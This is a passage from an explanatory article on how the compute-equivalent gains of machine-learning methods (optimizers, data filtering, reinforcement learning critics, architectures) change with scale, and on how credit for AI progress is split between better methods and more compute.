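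In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues compared ten language model designs, including the transformer, a mixture of experts and convolutional networks. The best design at one scale was often not the best at another. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the results for mixtures of experts as very noisy, but consistent with scaling similar to the dense transformer's.

### Optimizers

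AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo adjust each matrix of weights as a whole instead of treating its entries separately. Several groups have reported that such optimizers halve the compute needed for training.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attribute many of these reports to a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. They then carefully tuned eleven optimizers and tested them on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from matrix-based optimizers shrank to about 1.1 times on the largest model. A formula fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW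 at 7 billion parameters.

At a fixed model size, however, the advantage grew with the amount of training text. More compute can therefore shrink the gain if a developer uses it to train a larger model, or increase the gain if they use it to train on more data. Developers who train small models on a lot of text would keep more of the benefit.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the shrinking advantage. It derives rules for how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and combines them with a rule for weight decay. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept an advantage near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage otherwise disappeared quickly as models grew.

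Very small errors could produce this disagreement. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, which Qiu and colleagues cite for language models, the difference between a 1.4× gain and a 1.1× gain is only about 1.2% of the loss. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model from smaller models, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon.

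*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) frames the dispute as whether Muon changes the constant in the scaling law or the exponent. Most of the newer measurements suggest the constant:

- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fitted nearly identical exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW and Muon, with Muon needing 1.55 times less compute.
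- *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens than AdamW, with no clear trend as training grew longer. A different optimizer, ADANA, started behind Muon and caught up in longer runs.
- *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon kept its lead in image- and video-type generators from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters when compared step by step. Each step took longer, though, and AdamW reached intermediate levels of loss sooner by the clock.

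*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon got worse as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon performed well in every setting. Optimizers that use only the sign of each adjustment beat AdamW in small models trained with large batches, but lost that lead in larger models.

Bad tuning can reverse the apparent trend in how a method's benefit changes with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a variant of Muon that changes how weight decay works. Comparisons with an untuned baseline overstated the variant's benefit about tenfold, and this inflated benefit shrank as models grew. Once the baseline was tuned, the small remaining benefit grew with model size. The evidence for that growth comes from only three model sizes, all tiny, and only the smallest had repeated runs.

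A roughly constant gain of about 1.4× fits most of this evidence, at least for language models up to about a billion parameters. The decline that Wen and colleagues measured could be real, but it is too small to distinguish from the effect of imperfect settings.

### Filtering the training data

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect. One widely used filter removes about 98% of it, which helps a great deal in small training runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful.

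In one experiment, researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as was useful. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters helped regardless of how long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than training on any of the five filtered versions.

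Larger models even tolerated deliberately scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, using up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text. After enough training, a model of 330 million parameters reached a lower loss with the shuffled documents than with the original text alone, except at the largest amount. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together.

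As the supply of text grows, it takes more compute for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text from one of the standard filters after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, but took about ten passes with a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to an archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that the filter would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current training runs, which they put at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

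The estimate extends the trend to an archive 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested, so the exact threshold is unreliable. Filtering still helps today's developers. The result also depends on a limited supply of text. A strict filter makes a large model train repeatedly on the same few documents, while the discarded ones contain something new. A developer with enough clean text for the whole run would not face that trade-off. Mohri and colleagues add that synthetic training data might delay or prevent the reversal, and that they tested only dense transformers.

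### Reinforcement learning

After a language model learns to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. Forethought argues that this probably works much better at scale, because a small model that almost never succeeds produces almost no successful behaviour to reinforce. It calls the evidence suggestive, because nobody has measured a compute-equivalent gain across scales for reinforcement learning as a whole.

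Such measurements exist for the choice between two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going, which helps to identify the steps that led to success. GRPO has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same task. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, mostly with small simulated control problems but also with language models of 3 and 4 billion parameters.

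In one experiment, a language model carried out long tasks on a computer's command line. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, a gain of about 3.8× from PPO's critic. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less compute, so the critic's gain fell to between 0.7× and 0.8×. A large batch averages out much of the noise that the critic is meant to reduce, but training the critic still takes compute.

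Wei and colleagues varied compute by changing the number of attempts, not the size of the model, and ran each command-line experiment once. The crossing point also depends on the task's difficulty. In a simulated pendulum problem with 5 actions per attempt, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4. The batch size needed rose to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. If developers use larger budgets for longer tasks, the critic could remain useful even as compute grows.

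In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to longer reinforcement learning runs. They found that some choices raise the curve's ceiling, while others mainly change how fast a run approaches it. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, larger batches learn more slowly at first but reach a higher final level. A short trial would therefore favour the wrong batch size. When two methods have different ceilings, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value for performance above the lower ceiling.

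### Growing, level and shrinking gains

The table sorts the main results by their direction within each comparison. Where a figure lies beyond the tested range, the entry says so.

| Direction | Innovation | Gain | Scale tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Fine-grained mixture of experts | 20× at 10^20 FLOP, over 40× beyond 10^25 (both extrapolated) | Up to about 7 × 10^19 FLOP | Krajewski and colleagues |
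| Growing | Mixture of experts with 3.1% of experts active | Over 7× at 10^22 FLOP | Up to 28 billion parameters | Tian and colleagues |
| Growing | Vision transformer instead of convolutional network | Behind on small datasets, 2–4× on the largest | 1.3 to 300 million images | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| Growing, weak evidence | Sparse attention | 0.52×, then about 1× or more | 50 and 110 million parameters | Sanderson and colleagues |
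| Level | Four refinements to the 2017 transformer | 1.33× together | 1.6 to 29 million parameters | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Level | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× | Gain at 3.6 million parameters, slopes over a wider range | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Level | Muon, SOAP and Shampoo with scaled settings | About 1.4× | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues |
| Shrinking | Muon and SOAP with separately tuned settings | 1.4×, falling to 1.1× | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters | Wen and colleagues |
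| Shrinking, weak evidence | Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48×, falling to 1.80× | 50 and 110 million parameters | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Reversing | Filtering web text | Helps at low compute, hurts at high compute | 15 million to 7 billion parameters, up to 10 billion distinct tokens | Mohri and colleagues |
| Reversing | A critic in reinforcement learning | 3.8×, falling to 0.7–0.8× | 128 to 2,048 attempts per update | Wei and colleagues |

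## Why would a method pay off mainly at large scale?

The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, while most later refinements gave about the same gain at every scale. Some proposed explanations for this difference concern how much a network learns from each operation, and others concern how fast or cheaply a chip performs the operations.

### Built-in assumptions

A specialised network has an assumption about its data built in. A convolutional network, for example, assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. This helps when examples are scarce, because the network has less to learn from them. Given plenty of examples, a more flexible network learns the same pattern and can also learn the exceptions that the assumption rules out. The flexible network should therefore do worse on small datasets and better on large ones, as vision transformers did compared with convolutional networks.

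The LSTM's design also assumes that a fixed-size summary of the text so far is enough to predict what comes next, an assumption the transformer does not make.

Chemistry provides a counterexample. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it and leaves the energy unchanged. Some network designs build in this rule, with more or less detailed geometry, and others have to learn it. The last column below is calculated from the exponents:

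| Design | Treatment of rotation | Scaling exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Learned from data | 0.14 | about 130× |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple vectors | 0.17 | about 55× |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.26 | about 15× |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.40 | about 6× |

The basic network fell further behind as compute increased, whereas it would have caught up if learning the rotation rule took only a fixed amount of compute. Adding transformed copies of the training molecules did not change this. In a test with 1% of the data and 100 passes through it, the copies prevented overfitting, but the exponent stayed at 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing. An extra penalty for breaking the rotation rule also left the compute exponent unchanged.

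A likely reason for the contrast with images is that the rotation rule holds exactly for every molecule, so more data never contradicts it, while the assumption about neighbouring pixels is only roughly right. If so, weak assumptions would help at scale only where the stronger ones are partly wrong.

The four designs differ in more than their treatment of rotation, so the table does not isolate the effect of that treatment. But within eSEN alone, more detailed geometric features also gave a steeper slope. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite an earlier study in which flexible networks matched the specialised ones when trained on transformed copies of the data with enough compute. Their own comparison leaves out ordinary transformers, which they could not train stably on this task.

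### Bottlenecks that tighten with scale

Another explanation is that the method removes something that keeps a design from using more compute. A weakness that hardly matters in a small network can become the main limit in a large one, so a method that removes it will look minor at small scale. On this view, research on network design mainly serves to let scaling continue, and small improvements in loss are a by-product.

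The LSTM's difficulty with long texts is the standard example. To teach the network that an early word matters, the training procedure has to pass a correction back through every later step. If each step shrinks the correction by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, and the LSTM's design reduces it but does not remove it. Attention connects the two words directly, so the correction does not have to pass through the steps between them. A similar problem arises between layers, and transformers ease it with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

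Other bottlenecks are storage and stability. A mixture of experts increases how much a model can store. In large transformers, the scores that attention assigns to earlier tokens can grow until training breaks down. Normalizing the scores prevents this but makes little difference to a small model's loss.

A bottleneck can produce a growing gain even if it leaves the scaling exponent alone. Suppose a new method has a reducible loss of C^(−0.10), and the old method has the same loss plus 0.02 that no amount of compute can remove. The numbers are invented, and C is the new method's compute:

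| Compute C (toy units) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.418 | 0.398 | 1.7× |
| 10^8 | 0.178 | 0.158 | 3.9× |
| 10^12 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 45× |
| 10^16 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 8 million× |

The new method's loss falls to 0.02 just below 10^17, and beyond that point the old method can never match it. Over a short range of compute, the old method's curve would look much like a straight line with a shallower slope. The LSTM's measured slope could therefore come from the early part of a curve that levels off.

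The speech and text experiments gave no sign of such a floor, but the LSTM runs on text covered too narrow a range of compute to rule one out.

Some bottlenecks waste a larger share of compute as models grow. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) studied one such bottleneck in the transformer. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, the total grows with depth and later layers change it less and less. Larger models usually have more layers, so they waste more of their depth.

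Chen and colleagues rescaled the running total at a few points in the network and added back an early version of the input. The gain rose from 1.12× at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25× at 10^20. When they made the networks wider but not deeper, the gain stopped growing, as the explanation predicts. At 10^20 FLOP, a network with the change used 24 layers before its prediction settled, while an equally deep network without it used 20.

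They then tried starting with a shallower network and copying its middle layers partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so much of a deep network may be idle early on. With both changes, the gain rose from 1.30× at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55× at 10^20. To test the trend, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with about eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and it did slightly better than predicted. They trained no ordinary transformer at that scale, so the model's estimated gain of 1.8× relies on an extrapolation of how one would have performed.

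Fixing a known weakness doesn't always produce a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a newer form of normalization and better learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more reliable. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using the older SGD optimizer with batches of more than 128 sequences, though with smaller batches SGD had nearly the same slope as AdamW. A bottleneck can therefore make large runs fail without affecting the slope of the runs that succeed. A compute-equivalent gain measured between successful runs doesn't capture the benefit of removing such a bottleneck.

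The bottleneck explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since almost any successful method can be said to have removed a bottleneck. It is more convincing when someone measures the bottleneck separately, as Chen and colleagues did with depth. Another measurable bottleneck is the compute that attention needs for long texts. Beck and colleagues found that the best transformer for a given compute budget gets smaller as the texts get longer, because attention takes up more of the budget. The best size for their recurrent network, the xLSTM, hardly changed.

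### Methods that need some initial success

Some methods only work on a model that is already fairly capable. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case, because it needs some successes to reinforce. A model that solves a task once in ten tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 tries has about a 0.6% chance. If every attempt fails, a method that learns by comparing attempts gets no training signal, and the compute used for them is wasted.

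Such a method would add almost nothing below some level of model ability, and its benefit could rise quickly above that level. Davidson and colleagues noted that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, which fits this pattern.

But the threshold depends on the task as well as the model. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models of only 3 and 4 billion parameters on long command-line tasks. A developer can also start with easier tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves. A threshold may therefore explain why a method fails with a particular small model and task, but it does not mean the method needs a frontier training run.

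### Speed and cost

Sanderson and colleagues explain that an LSTM needs n sequential steps to process n tokens, whereas attention needs a constant number however long the text is. Modern chips perform thousands of operations at once, so a network that works through a text step by step leaves much of the chip idle. The problem gets worse with longer texts and more chips.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main algorithms for neural networks, for example, existed for decades before graphics chips made large networks practical. Those chips are also very good at large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's calculations.

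Both arguments are about time and money, and neither can account for a difference in scaling exponents per FLOP. On the same chips, the two kinds of gain are related by

gain in time = g(C) × (u_new/u_old)

where g(C) is the compute-equivalent gain and u is the share of the chip's peak speed that each method achieves. An LSTM that left its chip idle 90% of the time would take ten times as long to train as one that kept it fully busy, but its loss would follow exactly the same curve against FLOP. The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured therefore need another explanation.

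FlashAttention saves time but not operations, so Sanderson and colleagues put its formal compute-equivalent gain at 1×. In their experiments, it made training about 1.3 times as fast for a model of 50 million parameters and 1.5 times as fast for one of 110 million. The gain in time may grow with scale while the gain in FLOP stays flat, although two model sizes are not much evidence. Sanderson and colleagues also quote results for multi-query attention, which saves memory. It cut the time a translation model took to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, but left its training time almost unchanged.

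There is evidence against both arguments even when the measure is time. The xLSTM is recurrent but trains in parallel, so recurrence itself does not cause the sequential bottleneck. Networks with built-in rotation rules often use graphics chips less efficiently than simpler ones, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that these networks still had steeper slopes when loss was plotted against GPU-hours.

Speed can still affect FLOP measurements indirectly. Researchers can try more settings with a fast method than with a slow one, so over several years they will tune it better. Some of the LSTM's measured disadvantage may come from having had less tuning.

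### Theories in which the data set the exponent

A long-standing view holds that a better method should not change the exponent of the scaling curve, because the exponent comes from the data and the network design only shifts the curve. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that better architectures left the exponent unchanged. Bansal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for machine translation in 2022.

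Bahri and colleagues, among others, developed theories of why this might be so. One argument relies on the geometry of the data. If the data vary in d independent ways and there are D examples, the typical distance from a new case to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 4 times as many examples if d is 2, and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. If a network's errors depend on that distance, the scaling exponent depends on d, which is a property of the data.

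The chemistry results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and allowing for rotation removes only three of them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh argue that such a small reduction is unlikely to explain a rise in the exponent from 0.14 to 0.40.

For language, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated an exponent from the text alone. Their theory covers the case where the amount of training text is the limit, and it depends on how far back a model can learn to look:

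1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
2. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured links is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a link only if it is stronger than the noise, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. A model that can look back n tokens is still left with some avoidable uncertainty about the next one, which falls as n^(−γ).

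Combining these steps gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, they were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection closely followed the predicted slopes. With the Wikipedia value of β, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.7 times as much text.

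The formula has no term for the network's design, but it assumes that the network quickly learns to make good use of every token within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that shallow networks don't do this and have much worse exponents. They suggest that a broad class of deep networks might share the exponent set by the data. Their experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, so the results cannot show whether the theory holds for models that read 100,000 tokens at once.

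The one-layer LSTM might well fail the condition. It was shallow, and its training procedure traced errors back through only 32 tokens, which is about the usable distance in these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens also suggests this. If this explains the LSTM's shallow slope, deep recurrent networks that handle long texts well should have about the same slope as transformers, and the xLSTM does.

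A power law in the loss need not come from a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws for networks trained on random walks, sequences that move from point to point on a graph, even when the data contained no power laws. The exponents still depended on the data, falling as it became more complex, from simple word pairs up to natural language. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network learns its own features or relies on fixed ones.

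### A theory in which neither data nor design matters

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that general properties of today's language models fix the exponents, whatever the details of data or design. They break the reducible loss into three parts:

- Too little training adds a loss that falls as the one-third power of training time. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities.
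- A narrow network has to squeeze many concepts into few dimensions, where they interfere with each other. This loss is inversely proportional to width.
- Layers mostly do similar work and average out each other's errors. The remaining loss is inversely proportional to depth.

The number of parameters N is proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), so the combined loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). The best split of compute C makes model size and data each grow as C^(1/2). The result is

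reducible loss ∝ C^(−1/6)

or an exponent of about 0.167.

This exponent is close to the 0.154 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, but much higher than the values of about 0.1 that Gundlach and colleagues and Porian and colleagues measured for transformers. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. This restriction may explain the gap, but it also makes the theory harder to test. They present the theory as a hypothesis and consider the evidence for the width and depth terms weaker than the evidence for the training time term.

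They also suggest how to reconcile their view with exponents that depend on the data. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the data may set the slope. Later, the predictions become more concentrated, and the one-third law sets the slope instead.

### Comparing the predictions

These theories disagree about when two lines on a plot of loss against compute should be parallel:

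| What sets the exponent | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Parallel lines for different designs on the same data, new slopes on new data | Similar slopes for old and modern transformers (Gundlach and colleagues) and for the xLSTM and transformer (Beck and colleagues), slopes predicted from text (Cagnetta and colleagues) | The LSTM's shallow slope in text and speech, the chemistry results (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh) |
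| General properties of language models | Parallel lines for most data and designs, with an exponent near 1/6 | Fits to three families of large models (Liu and Gore) | Exponents near 0.1 in smaller studies, different slopes for different texts |
| The design, at least in part | Lines that move apart on the same data | The LSTM and chemistry results, changes to depth (Chen and colleagues) | Unchanged exponents in Hestness and colleagues' and Bansal and colleagues' work, constant gains from most refinements |

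The data theory and the bottleneck explanation together fit most of the language results. The data would set the slope for any network that can use them well, and a design with a serious bottleneck would fall short of that slope. Replacing such a design brings a gain that grows quickly with compute, while refining an already good design brings a roughly constant gain.

The changes to depth fit this account less well, because they steepened the slope of an ordinary transformer. Liu and Gore expected changes of this general kind to affect only the height of the curve, unless they altered the underlying mechanisms. But the effect is small, since a rise from 1.30× to 1.55× over a hundredfold increase in compute implies an exponent only about 4% larger. In the text experiments, the 2017-style transformer's exponent was about 33% larger than the LSTM's, and in chemistry the best design's exponent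 was nearly three times the basic network's.

A difference of 4% would be easy to miss. When Chen and colleagues trained their modified network with settings tuned for an ordinary transformer, its loss at one size rose by only 0.008, but the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Older studies that found parallel lines may have overlooked differences this small, but they are much less likely to have missed one as large as the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

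## Are better methods and cheaper compute rival explanations of progress?

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known argument that compute drives progress in AI. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and programs that relied on massive search or learning overtook theirs. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 searched deeply through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode what human players know.

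Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing budget were fixed, and in that case using human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results. But much more computation soon becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others.

People read the essay in two ways. Some take it to mean that cheap compute did the work and the choice of method hardly mattered. Others take it to mean that cheap compute rewarded the few methods able to use it. The second reading is closer to what Sutton wrote, because he recommends particular kinds of method, search and learning, on the grounds that they keep improving with more compute. In the language of scaling laws, a program full of human knowledge has the better constant and a general one has the better exponent. (The chemistry results show that built-in knowledge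 can improve the exponent too, if it is exactly right.)

It would make sense to ask what share of progress came from compute if the choice of method hardly mattered, but that share would be harder to interpret if extra compute helped only certain methods.

### Dividing the credit

The fits for the LSTM and the modern transformer show the difficulty. They give these reducible losses at 10^16 FLOP and at the compute typical of notable models in 2023:

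| Design | 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.31 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.76 |

From the top left corner to the bottom right, both the method and the compute change, and the natural logarithm of the loss falls by 1.49. Giving the LSTM more compute accounts for 0.94 of this (63%), and switching to the transformer at 10^16 FLOP accounts for 0.18 (12%). The remaining 0.37 (25%) appears only if both change.

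The credit therefore depends on which change comes first. If compute grows first, the later switch to the transformer seems to be worth 37%. If the switch comes first, it seems to be worth only 12%, and compute gets 88%. Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory, average over the possible orders and here give about 75% to compute and 25% to the method. Each cause gets half of the part that needs both. Two causes that did not interact could produce the same split, so we can't tell from the Shapley figures alone whether compute and the method interact, or how much.

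Both losses in the right-hand column are extrapolations, and the LSTM's is for about five orders of magnitude more compute than its largest training run used. With the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the part that needs both the better method and more compute would be 18% if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, 31% if it were a quarter larger, and zero if the exponents were equal.

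It also depends heavily on how one measures performance:

| Measure of progress | Compute alone | Method alone | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 79% | 22% | about 0% |
| Logarithm of reducible loss | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Compute an LSTM would need to match the result | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

In plain loss, the transformer's lead is about 0.56 at both levels of compute, so the two effects add. The logarithm of loss is a sensible compromise because, when scaling lines are straight, it gives the same shares as the logarithm of effective compute. The choice of measure is still a convention, but it doesn't affect the growth in the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which rises from about 15× to several thousand if these fits hold.

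In some fields, researchers can test old and new methods on both old and new hardware. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. The same test for language models would require training an old LSTM with the amount of compute used in 2023.

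The gains from better algorithms also depend on scale in other areas of computer science. Ho and colleagues cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which better algorithms mattered more as problems got larger. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware.

### What the published shares measure

Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values for language models from their fitted equation, using pairs of models from different years. The table adds together their figures for larger models and more data, and likewise for more efficient use of each:

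| Older model | Newer model | More compute | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all their pairs, compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and methods for 5–40%. Methods' share is smaller in later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason is that investment in compute sped up, since they found no sign that methods had begun to improve more slowly. They also report that a similar analysis of image classifiers by Erdil and Besiroglu gave methods a larger share, 25–70%.

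These figures rest on an equation in which all designs have the same scaling exponents. If the transformer's advantage is that it improves faster with scale, the equation cannot count that advantage as an effect of the method, and some of it will be counted as an effect of compute. For example, the step from the LSTM of 2016 to the transformer of 2018 replaced the whole network design, yet the analysis attributes 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters.

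Separately, Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer as lowering the reducible loss by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of about 60× to this study, but it may come from Hernandez and Brown's work on translation, which Ho and colleagues cite.) Ho and colleagues add that 7.2× could be too low if the transformer also made it more convenient for developers to use more compute. In that case, some of the progress credited to compute depended on the transformer.

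### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute, and changed nothing else, the models' efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to a dense transformer, it would stay at 2×, their estimate of the gain from mixture of experts.

The 63% comes entirely from rising compute. In the rounded fits, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.33 or 0.39, depending on the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues assume compute budgets grow 4.1× a year, so the gain grows by 59% or 73% a year. As long as budgets keep rising, anyone who measures against the LSTM will keep finding rapid progress, even if nobody improves on current methods.

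Using a more recent reference algorithm removes most of this effect. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is about 3.3×. If the company instead tests both sets of methods at the 2025 budget, the gain is 2.5×. The difference is modest because the two budgets are only one year's growth in compute apart.

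Even among current models, the measured gain depends on which one is the reference. In September, the AI company Magic compared its training recipe with those of leading open models in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Its compute-equivalent gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48× on private code, 45× on research papers and 127× on mathematics. Over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gains were 47×, 35× and 15×. Mathematics showed the largest of the three gains over DeepSeek's model but the smallest over Nvidia's.

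### Is it compute or time?

Most estimates express progress in methods as a yearly rate, but Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute may be the underlying cause of that progress. In their reconstruction of 2012 to 2023, the switch to the transformer and a better split between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gain, measured in logarithms. The gains from both changes grow with compute, so once developers had adopted them, measured efficiency would have kept rising as compute budgets rose.

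The 88% is a share of the 3,360× that the reconstruction can account for. As a share of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated, it would be about 72%. The reconstruction also assigns each year a level of compute from the historical trend, so time and compute rise together by assumption. It therefore cannot test whether growing budgets produced most of the trend, only show that they could have.

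The argument implies that developers with small budgets saw much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better methods at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20×. That is less than the 32× improvement in hardware that ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would give.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes how a single switch, from the LSTM to the transformer, can yield a growing advantage. If the transformer's lead grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 and nothing else changed, Ho and colleagues' approach, as he reads it, would still produce an estimate that methods improved by about 39% a year. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, have added less than a 10× gain since 2018.

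A commenter on the essay doubted that the approach would make this error. Ho and colleagues' data include many transformers of different sizes from the same year, so the fit should show no effect of date if later models with the same compute were no better. That reasoning holds if the equation has the correct slope for transformers, but the equation uses one slope for transformers and older designs together. If that slope is too shallow for transformers, extra compute lowers their loss by more than the equation predicts. Because larger models also tend to be later, the fit wrongly counts that extra improvement as an effect of date. The commenter conceded that the close link between date and compute makes the results very noisy.

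Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of the 2024 study, accepts that scale dependence probably explains part of the measured progress. His own best guess, that efficiency improves 10× a year, would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The two designs are far too similar for that to be plausible. But he doubts that scale dependence explains all the progress, because models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

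Another difficulty is that some improvements could count as either methods or compute. Byrnes imagines a company whose training runs use 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%, which they could reasonably call a 1.5× improvement in methods. An outsider would see constant efficiency and more compute, and anyone who counted both the methods improvement and the added compute would count the same gain twice.

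Much engineering work may be of this kind. According to published figures listed by a commenter, large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Without that work, the percentage would presumably have fallen as companies linked more chips together.

### Data as a third cause

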